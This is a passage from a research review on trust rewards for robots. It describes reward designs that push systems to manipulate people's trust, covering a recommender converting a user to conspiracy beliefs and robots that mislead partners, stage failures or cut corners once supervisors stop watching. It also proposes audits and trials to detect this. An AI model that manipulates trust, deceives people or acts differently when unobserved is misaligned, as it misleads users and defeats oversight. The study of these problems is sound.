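Under the task reward alone, trust affects the robot's score only through what the person does later. Adding a trust reward means the robot can raise its score by gaining trust even when that trust helps nobody. How much this matters depends on what the robot can do to get the reward. The bonus that Guo and colleagues used in 2021 depends on whether the robot's advice matches the facts, which the robot can influence only by choosing what to advise. A robot rewarded according to people's ratings would have many more ways to increase its reward.

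One option is to be good company. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), 80 students took turns with a robot dog to search an outdoor area for cubes that helped to decipher a code. A hidden researcher controlled the dog. For half the students the dog found useful cubes, and for the other half it mostly failed. Independently of this, the dog either kept its distance or paid attention to its partner, following them around, hopping when they found something useful and lowering its head when they didn't. Afterwards the dog recommended answers to nine visual puzzles, and five of its answers were wrong.

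Students who had watched an attentive dog fail reported about as much trust in its abilities as those who had worked with a competent dog. They also followed its wrong answers about as often. Students trusted a failing dog much less when it had not been attentive. In interviews, 68% of those with the attentive but incompetent dog expressed high trust in it, compared with 30% of those whose dog was neither attentive nor competent.

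The effect of attention on trust in an incompetent dog was clear in what people said on the questionnaire (p < 0.001) but borderline in what they did in the puzzles (p = 0.05). With about twenty people per group, the study could also have missed a moderate difference between the attentive but incompetent dog and the competent dogs. Manor and colleagues suggest that a warehouse robot could use attentive gestures to keep a worker's trust despite occasional errors. For a designer worried about overtrust, the same result is a warning that a robot scored on trust ratings might gain more from learning the happy dance than from improving its scan.

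*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a general account of this problem. It replaces the single fixed reward function of an ordinary MDP with a family of functions R_θ, where θ stands for whatever in the person's mind affects how they judge an action, including their beliefs, preferences and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. The paper defines influence by comparing how θ develops under the system's policy with how it would develop if the system did nothing. A scoring rule creates an *incentive* to influence when every policy that is best under the rule makes θ develop differently than it would if the system did nothing.

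In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob. He rates the first one at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. If the system's score is the sum of the ratings Bob gives at the time, it gains by converting him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead. Asking Bob only at the end is worse, because the system then gains by converting him even if it plans a single step. A robot rewarded according to a trust questionnaire after the mission would have the same problem, since anything that improved the final answers would raise its reward.

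Shortening the planning horizon removes some incentives to influence people. A robot that plans one site at a time can't gain by lowering someone's trust now to exploit it later. But a short horizon can also hide the later harm from influence. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender system that gets more clicks today from clickbait but loses the user's trust over time, a problem that led YouTube to explore longer horizons. They conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

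People don't necessarily notice that a robot is misleading them. In an experiment by Losey and Sadigh, ten volunteers used a keyboard to balance a simulated pendulum while a virtual robot pushed on it too. The robot's goal was to keep the pendulum upright and to get the person to do more of the work. One version always helped, while the other began by pushing the pendulum off balance so that the person would take over. This made people contribute more, although the pendulum spent less time upright.

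On a seven-point scale, people rated their agreement that the robot wanted the pendulum upright at 5.60 for the helpful version and 3.45 for the other. Yet they felt they understood the two robots about equally well (5.45 and 5.05, a difference that could easily be chance). The sample was small, at ten people, but the result suggests that asking people whether they understand a robot is a poor way to tell whether it has misled them.

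### Which influence is acceptable

One objection is that any robot that deals with people influences them. An honest robot advising a searcher changes the searcher's trust whenever its advice proves right or wrong, and a tutor or physiotherapist who had no influence would be useless. Misleading someone can even leave them better off. Losey and Sadigh simulated a person and a robot pushing a table together, in which the robot first pulled the table away from the goal to suggest that pushing was costly for it. The person then did more of the work, and both ended with lower costs than under the two alternative strategies. Losey and Sadigh see a use for this in rehabilitation, where a robot that helps too much can hold a patient back.

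Carroll and colleagues accept the reply but still find no formula that separates good influence from bad. They compare eight possible objectives, such as following the person's original preferences or those they would have had without the system. Each either can lead to influence that seems wrong or makes the system so cautious that it often does nothing. They also note that the same mathematics can describe a welcome change or an unwelcome one, depending on how it is interpreted.

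The most cautious of their objectives allows only policies that every version of the person, before and after any influence, would rate at least as highly as the system doing nothing. This is probably too strict for general use, but the comparison with doing nothing is helpful in the search mission, where the robot cannot stay silent. A person who relies only on their own judgement and the intelligence report loses about 49 points per site. A contrarian with a trust of 0.33 loses about 61 with an honest robot and 53 with one that always lies, so silence would be better than either if a contrarian who receives no advice also loses about 49. Ignoring effects on later sites, the same holds on average for any contrarian with a trust between about 0.17 and 0.83.

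When trust is between about 0.17 and 0.5, the manipulation that the trust bonus was supposed to prevent is only the better of two bad options. Above 0.5, honest advice is better. Letting the robot stay silent could remove much of its reason to lie without any trust reward. A bonus for correct advice would work against this, because silence would not earn it.

Where the robot does speak, one reasonable test is whether it would still influence people who knew how it was doing so. A person can be told that the robot has been right at nine of ten sites and still trust it more because of that record, but a robot that recommends the opposite of what it believes would probably lose its influence as soon as the person was told. A patient can also agree in advance to a robot that holds back help, though it is less clear that the volunteers with the pendulum could agree to what their robot did.

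### People who already trust too much

A trust bonus raises people's trust in the robot, which helps only if they trust it too little. In some settings, people follow robots even when the robots have given them good reason not to.

In the best-known example, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) staged a fire for *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*. A robot guided each participant to a meeting room, and the researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off the alarm. The robot pointed to an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway the participant had come in through. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had just watched it do badly at finding the meeting room.

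Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports that the whole project involved 42 volunteers and included smaller trials with other kinds of failure. Some people followed the robot even after an experimenter had told them it had broken down. They began to question it only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and even then some went towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

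Trust may not fully explain why participants followed the robot. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations that the researchers considered. Participants may have known that they were in no real danger, followed out of politeness, or thought they had to follow to complete the experiment. Whatever the reason, they followed the robot despite its past failures, so a robot that estimated their willingness to follow from its own record would have been badly wrong. In simulations without a realistic emergency, however, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes, according to the Georgia Tech Research Institute.

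*Who Should I Believe?* (2025) found a similar result in a calmer setting, where a family healthcare robot contradicts what people remember. Many participants suspected a malfunction or interference by someone else but were still likely to do what the robot recommended. This happened whether the robot disclosed a little or a lot about its information, so disclosure alone may not prevent overtrust. The study suggests that accepting a machine's instructions takes less effort than questioning them.

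These results make the reverse-psychology model look dangerous as well as doubtful. Suppose a guide robot starts with a partner at (50, 50) and makes one mistake. Under the Beta model, the partner's trust falls to 0.42. A robot that expects reverse psychology would then point to the wrong exit so that the person takes the right one, but everyone in the main experiment would have followed it to the wrong exit.

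### An audit

Most of these faults are easy to find in simulation if the designer looks at more than the shaped reward and the final level of trust. Six checks cover the cases above.

1. Score the shaped policy on the task reward alone, and compare it with having no robot. With the deadlier threats, this check catches the robot that is right as often as possible, because its partner would do better by wearing gear everywhere.

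2. Keep the robot's assumptions fixed and change the person. Try someone who falls back on their own judgement, a contrarian, someone who follows everything, and someone who stops listening after catching a lie. If any of them would do better without the robot, the designer should at least let it stay silent.

3. List the robot's advice at every site for the same danger and the same trust. If the advice changes from one site to another, the cause must be the bonus schedule or the approaching end of the mission. An average can hide this, since a robot that lies only at the last of fifteen sites is still honest 93% of the time.

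4. Change each of the four payoffs in turn, work out by hand where good advice should switch from "no gear" to "gear", and check that the robot switches there for a fully trusting person. With the 2021 bonus and the deadlier threats, the answer should be 0.228, and the robot switches at 0.293 at the first site.

5. Run the same sites with and without the person learning the truth afterwards. The designer should compare the advice with a log of the robot's scans, because a lie that happens to match the facts looks like a success. This check would expose the hidden lies in the Cheat game, and also a robot that changes its plan once supervision drops.

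6. Compare trust with accuracy separately for easy and hard sites. An honest robot is right about 94% of the time at d = 0.06 and half the time at d = 0.5. A person who trusts it at 0.75 everywhere looks well calibrated on average but trusts it too little at the first kind of site and too much at the second. It also helps to count how often people follow advice that is wrong, as Manor and colleagues did.

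The gap between trust and accuracy is useful for an audit but makes a poor reward. With the search mission's weights, trust in a robot that is right 75% of the time settles at 0.6, which leaves a gap of 0.15. A robot that is always wrong ends up with no trust, so its gap is zero.

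## Testing the robot with people

To find out whether a trust reward works, researchers would have to give two groups the same robot, with the reward switched on for only one group. Nobody appears to have published that experiment. The closest studies either compare robots that account for trust when planning with robots that don't, or give every participant a robot with a trust reward and record how their trust develops.

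### The table-clearing experiments

Chen and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons. The full scoring for their table-clearing task, which has three water bottles, one can and one glass, includes penalties for failure:

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Can of fish | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

Someone who wants the highest score should let the robot take the glass only if they think its probability of success, p, is above 75%, because the expected gain, 3p, equals the expected loss, 9(1 − p), at p = 0.75. The threshold for the can is 67%. Failing with a bottle loses no points.

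The researchers recruited 231 people online to fit their trust model, and kept 222 valid records. The robot always succeeded in one round of data collection and often failed in another. It followed an order the researchers had chosen in advance in half of the trials and a random order in the other half.

The researchers then built two robots with the same task reward and no trust term. The trust-aware robot used the fitted model to plan ahead, and it left the glass until last. The "myopic" robot treated people's trust in it as constant, so it started with the glass, then moved on to the can and finally the bottles. Each participant worked with only one robot, either by watching videos online or in a room with a real arm.

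| | Online | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 201 | 20 |
| Difference in score | F(1, 199) = 7.81, p = 0.006 | F(1, 18) = 11.22, p = 0.004 |
| Effect size (Cohen's d) | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Reduction in interventions, can | 54% | 100% |
| Reduction in interventions, glass | 31% | 71% |

The F-value compares the variation between the groups with the variation within them, and d is the difference between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. In both experiments, the trust-aware robot's team scored higher. The effect looks almost four times as large with the real robot, which Chen and colleagues attribute to inattentive online participants and to the difference between watching a video and being in the room with the robot. But the lab experiment had only ten people per robot, so the true d there could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 2.5.

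The robot never failed in either experiment. Every intervention therefore wasted points, and the more someone trusted the robot, the better their team was likely to do. Such an experiment can show harm from undertrust but not from overtrust.

The study also can't show that the robot needed to estimate anyone's trust. A robot that always started with the cheapest object and finished with the most fragile would probably have done about as well, but the study didn't include one.

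The higher scores did not come with higher trust. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen and colleagues report no significant difference in average trust between the two robots. They suggest that early successes count for more. People stopped the myopic robot more often, but those who let it take the glass at the start saw it do something difficult straight away, and their trust rose a lot. A trial that measured only trust would have missed the benefit of the trust-aware robot. (No significant difference isn't the same as no difference, of course, especially with twenty people.)

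Chen and colleagues then refitted the trust model to the real-robot data, with separate estimates for the first two objects and the last three. With the new model, the robot moved the can second instead of fourth, because a success with the can raised trust more when it came early. The new estimates come from twenty people and five objects each, and the researchers did not test the revised plan with people.

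### A robot that drops the glass

The same paper simulates a robot that drops the glass 90% of the time. The team loses 7.8 points on average if the person lets it try, so the person should step in. If the robot can't fail on purpose, its best plan is to reach for the glass first, while people are still wary enough to stop it.

Chen and colleagues then allowed the robot to fail deliberately and cut the reward for a bottle from 1 point to 0.3, so that the team lost less from a staged failure. The robot now began with the can to test the person's trust. It staged failures with the bottles only if the person let it go ahead with the can, which it took as a sign of high trust.

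They compared the task-maximising robot with one that maximised only trust. The trust-maximising robot began with the glass because people were most likely to step in at the start and so wouldn't see it fail. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the task-maximising robot averaged −1.33 points and the trust-maximising one −1.67. (The earlier version gave −1.36 and −1.65.) This result led Guo and colleagues to keep the task reward when they added their bonus.

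The difference is small, though, at about a tenth of a standard deviation. A trial with real people would need well over a thousand participants per robot to detect it. Both scores are also poor compared with the 2.9 points the team would earn if the person knew about the glass, took it themselves and left everything else to the robot. A warning that people believed would therefore earn the team about 4.2 points more than the staged failures.

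Chen and colleagues doubt that a warning is always enough. They give the example of Tesla, which tells drivers using its driver-assistance system to keep their hands on the wheel. Drivers who have gone thousands of miles without trouble may ignore this warning. That is a fair point, but nobody has tested whether staged failures work any better on people. A person who saw the robot drop three bottles might just as easily conclude only that it handles bottles badly.

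### A hundred sites with a trust bonus

In 2022, Bhat and colleagues tested a robot with a trust bonus on people. Participants played a soldier searching 100 houses in a 3D computer game. At each house, the robot, a drone, recommended either going straight in or sending for an armoured vehicle. The vehicle took about 10 seconds to arrive but protected the soldier completely. Without it, the soldier lost 5 points of health when meeting a threat. Participants earned $20 plus up to $10 for finishing quickly and in good health. After every house, they rated their trust in the drone's recommendations on a 100-point slider. The researchers excluded one of the 46 participants for failing an attention check.

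The Beta model's average error of 0.127 amounts to about 13 points on the slider. The researchers then used a clustering algorithm to sort people by how high their trust was and how well the model predicted it. They settled on three groups:

- *Bayesian decision makers* had fairly high trust that moved much as the model predicted.
- *Disbelievers* were also predictable, but their trust was generally low.
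- *Oscillators* had trust that changed rapidly, and the model predicted it badly.

Prediction error was one of the two criteria for sorting people, so "oscillator" partly means "someone the Beta model doesn't fit". A different trust model might divide people differently.

The study provides some evidence for predicting who will become a disbeliever. Disbelievers had lower expectations of automation than the other two groups, and they were less extroverted than the oscillators. But the researchers tested eight such traits, so a strict threshold for significance would be about p = 0.006. Only the result for expectations meets that threshold, by a small margin.

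The experiment can't show whether the bonus raised trust, because all 45 participants had a drone with the bonus. The drone's assumptions could also have turned some participants into disbelievers. It was programmed to assume reverse psychology, so it had an incentive to mislead anyone whose trust fell below 0.5 unless the bonus was large enough. The false advice would usually have lowered their trust further. The paper doesn't report the size of the bonus or how often the drone's advice contradicted its own scan, so readers can't tell whether this happened.

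### Comparisons since 2024

No trial from 2024 to 2026 seems to have compared shaped and unshaped rewards in tests with people. The closest is *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024), which studies when a robot should ask for help. Participants supervised a simulated robot that collects groceries from shelves. The robot could try to collect an object on its own or ask the person to steer its arm by joystick. If it tried on its own, the person could interrupt and take over.

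The team earned 3 points when the robot succeeded alone, 1 when it asked for help and nothing when the person interrupted. It lost 4 points for a failure. The robot succeeded 97% of the time when the way to the object was clear and 75% of the time when something blocked it.

The researchers first fitted a model to data from 33 people, treating trust as a hidden state that is either high or low. When an object was hard to reach, people with high trust let the robot try 94% of the time, and people with low trust 43%. A success with a hard object raised low trust to high with probability 0.64, while a success with an easy one did not raise it. The trust-aware robot therefore tried every easy object alone, and asked for help with a hard one unless it estimated at least a 73% chance that the person's trust was high. The comparison robot ignored trust and never asked for help.

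In a second experiment, each participant worked with both robots for 40 objects, in random order. Among the 18 people whose data the researchers kept, the median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the other (p = 0.0007). Average trust on a questionnaire was 50.7 for the trust-aware robot and 44.9 for the other (p = 0.034), compared with 44 before the experiment.

This study is better evidence than the table-clearing study that a robot can raise both trust and performance, because here the robot sometimes failed. But the gap in scores is suspiciously large. By the study's own figures, the robot that never asks should average about 76 points over 40 objects, and even a robot that always tried, with a person who never interrupted, would average only about 81. The 15-point difference is probably partly due to luck in when the robot failed, unless people were good at predicting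 failures or interrupted the comparison robot much more than the fitted model predicted.

The comparison robot also had little to gain by never asking for help. Mangalindan and colleagues calculated that it would earn 1.02 points on average by trying for a hard object and exactly 1 by asking. A slightly different estimate would have produced a robot that ignored trust and always asked for help with hard objects. Testing that robot too would have been useful, because people might simply prefer a robot that asks.

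A robot that asks for help may also score higher on the trust questionnaire. The fourteen items include how often the robot provides feedback and communicates with people, and asking for help increases both. The direct evidence that asking builds trust is weak. In the fitted model, a request for help with a hard object turned low trust into high trust with a probability of 0.13, but the uncertainty on that estimate is 0.17.

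*Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024), by two of the same researchers, gave the supervisor a second task, tracking a target. The robot that accounted for the person's trust and attention had a median score of 65.75, compared with 57 for a robot that always tried alone. People interrupted the first robot 16 times and the second 23 times. Again, the robots differed in how they modelled the person, and neither had a trust reward.

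The lane-merging study by Mun and colleagues included a trust term, but none of its three cars used the task reward alone. *Effects of Learning State Dependence of Reward Weights on Trust* (2025) compares two reward functions for a robot, but only in simulation, and it involves people only in learning one of the rewards. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* describes a plan to test a trust-management policy with people.

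### Four robots for the missing trial

The search mission is a good setting for the missing trial, because its simulations already predict what should happen. Four groups of people would each work with a robot that has the same scanner and searches the same sites:

| Robot | What it expects a distrustful person to do | Trust reward |
|---|---|---|
| Task-only | The opposite of its advice | None |
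| Fading-bonus | The opposite of its advice | The 2021 schedule, from 30 points down to almost nothing |
| Potential-based | The opposite of its advice | The 2023 formula with ε = 100 |
| Corrected-model | Use their own judgement | None |

If a robot with a reward bonus outperforms the task-only robot, the bonus might only be making up for a wrong model of the person. The corrected-model robot belongs in the trial to test this possibility. It could use the bounded-rationality disuse model from the 2024 simulation by Bhat and colleagues.

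The trial's usefulness depends on the size of ε. Guo and colleagues went up to 300 in their simulations. At 300, the potential-based robot is honest with anyone whose trust is above about 0.27, so it would give most people the same advice as the corrected-model robot, and the trial could show little difference between them. With ε = 100, it differs from both of the robots next to it in the table. For example, when a person's trust stays at 0.4 through a series of nearly safe sites with d = 0.06, and we ignore the effect on later sites, the fading-bonus robot is honest at the first four sites and lies from the fifth, while the potential-based robot lies at the first three and is honest from the fourth. Comparing them would show whether honesty does more good early or late in a mission.

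All four robots give nearly the same advice when trust is well above 0.5, so the trial would show little difference between them if everyone trusted the robot from the start. People often start out trusting. In the grocery study, Mangalindan and colleagues estimated the initial probability of high trust at 0.82. The trial therefore needs a practice round that lowers trust, for example ten sites where the robot is wrong at five. In the Beta model, with the search mission's weights, a person who starts at (50, 50) would finish practice at (100, 150), with a trust of 0.4. The practice wouldn't push people towards reverse psychology, because a robot that is wrong half the time gives them a reason to ignore its advice but not to do the opposite.

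### Missions and measurements

After practice, each participant would search fifteen sites in each of two missions. One mission is enough to compare scores, but Guo and colleagues argued in 2021 that manipulation could harm the partnership later. A second mission would show whether people notice the manipulation and change how they respond. With a few extra test sites, the whole session comes to about 45 sites. Bhat and colleagues' participants took about half a minute per site, so the session would last less than 25 minutes.

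Each person should meet only one robot, as in the table-clearing study. Mangalindan and colleagues' design, where everyone meets both robots, needs fewer people, but a bad experience with the first robot could affect trust in the second.

*Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024) measures trust with a slider that stays on the screen and keeps its position when the person lets go, which is less intrusive than asking for a rating after every site. The wording did not steer people towards any particular feature of the robot. People could fill in longer questionnaires after practice and after each mission, with separate questions about whether the robot's scan is accurate and whether the robot reports it honestly. At the end, they could choose whether to take the robot on a third mission. A few of them would play it for money, so that the choice has real consequences.

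To measure reliance, the researchers should count how often people follow the robot when it contradicts the intelligence report, since those choices reveal the most about trust.

To test whether people's trust is calibrated, the researchers would ask them, at a few easy sites and a few hard ones, to estimate the chance that the robot's advice is right. They would then compare the answers with how often that robot is right at such sites. A dishonest robot can score well on this measure if everyone distrusts it, so the trial should also report how often each robot's advice agreed with its own scan.

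The obvious measure of performance is the total of injuries and delays, but it depends heavily on luck. Even when a person always takes the better option, their score varies between missions with a standard deviation of about 130 points, purely because of where the threats turn up. In the 2021 simulation, with people who started out distrustful and followed the disuse model, the robot with the correct model scored 98 points better than the one without a bonus and 52 points better than the one with the fading bonus. The trial would need about 30 people per robot to have an 80% chance of detecting the larger difference in one mission, and about 100 per robot for the smaller.

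Scoring each choice by its average loss at that level of danger, whether or not a threat was present, would remove most of this noise. A hundred people per robot should then be plenty, for a total of 400, about twice as many as in Chen and colleagues' online comparison.

### A late failure

A trust reward could also make people trust a robot too much, and a score from ordinary sites might not reveal this. So the trial should end with a failure that people have the information to avoid.

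Before the first mission, every participant would learn that thick dust blinds the robot's scanner. Near the end, all four groups would visit the same two scripted sites. At both, the intelligence report puts the danger at 0.9 and the robot recommends going in without gear. At one site the air is clear and the robot is right. The other site is full of dust and has a threat inside. A person with calibrated trust follows the robot at the clear site and puts on the gear at the dusty one. Someone who follows it at both trusts it too much, and someone who refuses at both trusts it too little. Two choices are weak evidence about one person, but the rates of each pattern across a hundred people would be informative.

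The dusty site has to come second of the two, and people should rate their trust just before it and again after it. *Modeling and Evaluating Trust Dynamics in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2024) describes an experiment with 53 people that found a recency effect, in which people doubted a robot's competence more when their last memory of it was a failure. A questionnaire given only at the end would mostly measure people's reaction to the dust. Following the dusty site with two ordinary ones would show whether people go back to taking good advice.

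### What the results would mean

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The corrected-model robot has the best scores, and people trust it at least as much as the others | The trust bonus was making up for a wrong model of the person |
| The task-only robot has the best scores | Enough people are contrarian for honesty to cost points |
| The fading-bonus robot earns more trust than the potential-based one | Early honesty matters more than late honesty |
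| A robot with a trust reward earns more trust, but more people follow it into the dust | The reward produced overtrust |
| People stop responding to the task-only robot's false advice in the second mission | They worked out what it was doing, so a fixed model of their behaviour is wrong |

The first result would leave little reason to use a trust bonus in this kind of task. With the second, a designer would face the trade-off that the bonus was invented to handle, and would have to decide how many points honesty is worth.

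If the trial finds no difference between the robots, the researchers should check the log of recommendations before concluding that trust rewards don't matter. Most people's trust may have risen above 0.5 within a few sites, and from then on the four robots would have given nearly identical advice.

It would be sensible to run a much smaller test first. After the practice round, researchers could show people one site where the intelligence report puts the danger at 0.9 and the robot recommends gear. For people whose trust in the robot is 0.4, the disuse model predicts that about 19 in 20 will put the gear on, while the reverse-psychology model predicts 8 in 20. Testing twenty people for a few minutes each would be enough to tell whether three of the four robots are planning for behavior that very few people show.

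## Other ways to make the robot's objective earn trust

If most distrustful people go back to their own judgement, the robot has no incentive to lie to them, and a trust bonus has little to correct. But people can also distrust an honest robot because it gives less weight to injuries than they do, takes a route that makes no sense to them, or cuts in front of their car. Researchers have tried a different change to the robot's objective for each of these problems.

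### Learning how the person weighs health against time

Suppose a searcher minds delay half as much as the robot assumes, and so should start wearing gear at a danger of 0.23 instead of 0.47. The robot's advice is wrong for them at about a quarter of all sites, and if they always follow it, they lose about 2.9 points (11%) more per site than they need to. A bonus for advice that matches the facts makes this slightly worse, because it raises the robot's threshold for recommending gear.

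The robot could learn the weight instead. *Inverse reinforcement learning* works backwards from what people do to the reward they seem to be pursuing, and the Bayesian version keeps a probability for every possible answer. Bhat, Shi and colleagues give health a weight of w and time a weight of 1 − w, which leaves the robot one number to learn. After each choice, the robot updates its belief about w using the bounded-rationality disuse model. Let t be the person's trust, and let q(w) be the chance that someone with weight w would have chosen the recommended action unprompted. The robot multiplies its belief in each w by

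- t + (1 − t)·q(w) if the person follows the advice
- (1 − t)·(1 − q(w)) if they don't

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

In the second line, 1 − t is the same for every w, so it cancels. A refusal is therefore equally informative about a person's values at any level of trust. Agreement is less informative the more the person trusts the robot, because a trusting person would have agreed regardless of their values.

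For example, suppose the robot initially considers time weights of 0.2 and 0.1 equally likely, with health at 1, as in the search mission, and κ = 0.05. At a site with d = 0.35, it advises a person with a trust of 0.6 to go in without gear. If they wear the gear anyway, the probability of the lower weight rises from 0.5 to 0.64. If they follow the advice, the probability falls only to 0.46, and it would barely change if their trust were 0.9.

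At this rate, if the person does have the lower weight, the robot needs nearly 70 such sites, on average, to become 95% sure of it. About five are enough if the person chooses more consistently (κ = 0.2). A fifteen-site mission may therefore be too short for the robot to learn the weight, so a good starting guess matters a lot.

### What happened when the robot adopted the person's values

Bhat, Shi and colleagues tested this with 54 students, who each completed three 40-site missions with three different robots. One robot used fixed weights and assumed the person shared them. Another learned the person's weights and used them to predict trust and behaviour, but still acted on its own weights. The third learned the person's weights and adopted them.

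In the first experiment, with 30 of the students, the robots started with an estimate based on earlier participants, who mostly cared more about health than time. In the second, with the other 24, they started with a uniform prior, which treats every weight as equally likely.

| | Fixed weights | Learned, not adopted | Learned and adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good prior (30 people)** | | | |
| Average trust | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
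| Intention to rely on the robot (1–7) | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| Performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| **Uniform prior (24 people)** | | | |
| Average trust | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Trust after the last site | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Recommendations followed, of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on the robot (1–7) | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

With the uniform prior, trust rose a great deal when the robot adopted the person's weights, but hardly at all when it only knew them. This suggests that people were responding to the advice itself and not to better predictions of their trust.

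With the good prior, adapting did not increase trust. People also intended to rely less on the adaptive robot than on the fixed one (p = 0.012), and the researchers suggest that even small adjustments made it harder to predict. This was the only significant difference among seven outcomes, so it may be due to chance. The fixed robot with the good prior was also trusted slightly more than the adaptive robot that started with no prior information (0.73 against 0.65). These scores come from different groups, but all participants were students at the same university, so the comparison is at least suggestive. A designer with data from similar users may get most of the benefit by setting the weights well once.

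The fixed robot in the second experiment was probably a weak baseline. It weighted health and time equally, and in the simulation in Bhat and colleagues' 2024 chapter, a robot with those weights never has a reason to recommend protection. Meeting a threat unprotected and calling the armoured vehicle each lose 5 points after weighting, so the vehicle is no better even when a threat is certain. If the payoffs in the experiment were similar, the fixed robot was sending people in unprotected at almost every site, and 23 of the 40 held a threat.

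Performance did not differ significantly in either experiment. The score combined remaining health and time using the preferences that each person had stated before the mission, so it should have favoured a robot that served those preferences. The chapter's explanation is that people could see the scan result and the search times, and made much the same choices whatever the robot advised. The adaptive robot learned to recommend what they were going to do anyway. They felt more successful and less frustrated with it, even though their results were about the same. (With 24 people, the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of five or six points.)

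This makes the rise in trust harder to interpret. A robot that shares someone's priorities deserves more trust, but people may also trust an adviser simply because it agrees with them. An experiment could separate these two reasons for trust by hiding the scan result, so that following good advice would visibly change the score.

### When learning values can replace a trust bonus

Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) argue in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* that, with the bounded-rationality disuse model, a robot has no reason to manipulate trust as long as its values match the person's, so its reward needs no trust bonus. In an earlier test of the same three robots with 12 people, the adaptive one again earned the most trust.

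A robot whose values differ from the person's can gain by first giving advice the person likes, then using the resulting trust to push its own priorities. Matching the robot's values to the person's removes that motive, but a small motive to seek trust remains because trust in this model depends on how advice turns out. When two options are nearly equal, a robot that plans ahead still does slightly better by recommending the one that is more likely to look right afterwards.

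Learning a person's values also helps only where it changes the robot's advice. In the chapter's simulations, mismatched values damaged trust only a little when 30% of sites held a threat, but a lot when 70% did. Adapting made no clear difference for simulated people who cared more about time than health, because the robot that didn't adapt already told them to skip the protection.

A designer may also have good reason not to adopt someone's values completely. Bhat, Shi and colleagues give the example of a rehabilitation robot that must balance a patient's tolerance for pain against their long-term recovery. If it learned only from what the patient chose during painful exercises, it might infer that recovery hardly mattered to them.

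A single weight may also be too simple. A searcher who has already been hurt twice might care more about health than they did at the start. In the simulations in *Effects of Learning State Dependence of Reward Weights on Trust*, weights that changed with the state of the mission led to better trust and team performance than constant ones, especially when missions covered more of the possible states. The researchers chose risk levels that would make the two robots behave differently, so it is unclear how large the benefit would be in an ordinary mission.

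### Doing what the person expects

A robot may share someone's goals completely and still alarm them because it knows something they don't. Zahedi and colleagues model a supervisor whose map of a building differs from the robot's. In one task, bringing coffee to a room, the supervisor expects a route that costs the robot 12 units. The robot knows a route that costs 6, but that route is impossible on the supervisor's map. A supervisor who sees the robot take it may well conclude that the robot has gone wrong and stop it.

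The planner chooses between the *expected plan*, which is best on the supervisor's map, and the *cheapest plan*, which is best on the robot's. It divides trust into four levels and assumes that the supervisor watches less at higher levels. In the version that the researchers tested, the levels change as follows:

- After an expected plan, trust rises by one level.
- After a cheapest plan that nobody watched, trust also rises by one level, because the supervisor sees only that the job got done.
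- After a cheapest plan that the supervisor watched, trust falls by one level.

In most of the settings tested, the best policy used expected plans at the two lower levels of trust and lowest-cost plans at the two higher ones. The penalty for being stopped produces this policy even without a trust term.

Participants supervised a robot for ten rounds, and in each round they could either watch it or earn extra points by labelling images. The researchers recruited 79 people and assigned 24 to the trust-aware planner, 18 to a robot that always used the plans people expected, 17 to one that always used the most efficient plans and 20 to one that chose at random. They excluded anyone who had watched in three rounds or fewer, reasoning that these people had not seen enough of the robot. The published test statistics imply that 52 people remained, with 18, 10, 13 and 11 in the four groups, respectively.

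That exclusion rule is a problem because people who trust a robot stop watching it, so the rule probably removed some of the most trusting participants. The rule also excluded about 45% of the always-expected and random groups, compared with about 25% of the other two.

Trust after the last round averaged 0.74 for the trust-aware robot, 0.55 for the random one and 0.385 for the one that always took the lowest-cost plan. The gap between the trust-aware and lowest-cost robots is large (p = 0.0008, one-tailed). A mixed ANOVA, which compares how much trust changed between the first round and the tenth, gave weaker evidence (p = 0.096). Removing one possible outlier lowered that p-value to 0.043, so the result depends on a single person.

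The two tests can give different results because trust in the always-cheapest robot hardly changed over the ten rounds. Either that group was less trusting to begin with, or the first surprising plan lowered their trust before they filled in the first questionnaire. A trust rating before round one would have shown which explanation was right.

The cost comparison looks spectacular. The robot's plans and the supervisor's watching time together cost 156 on average with the trust-aware robot and 3,170 with the one that always did what people expected. (The paper's t-value of 9.63 doesn't fit its own means and standard deviations, which give about 3.2, but the difference would be significant either way.)

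Nearly all of that gap comes from one task:

| Task | Expected plan | Cheapest plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | 17 | 8 |
| 4 | 500 | 19 |

The robot received task 4 whenever trust was above 0.75. The robot that always followed the expected plan therefore earned high trust and then repeatedly incurred a plan cost of 500 units. Without that task, the planner could have saved at most 9 units of plan cost per round. The experiment shows that always meeting people's expectations can lead to very high plan costs, but only when the expected plan itself has a very high cost.

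### When nobody is watching

The planner saves money by behaving differently once people stop checking on it. *To Monitor Or Not* (Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati, 2019), an earlier paper by two of the planner's designers, examines the same situation from the supervisor's side. It describes a robot that has to deliver coffee and a parcel. Making two trips is safe, while carrying both on one tray saves a trip but might spill coffee on the parcel, and some supervisors would object.

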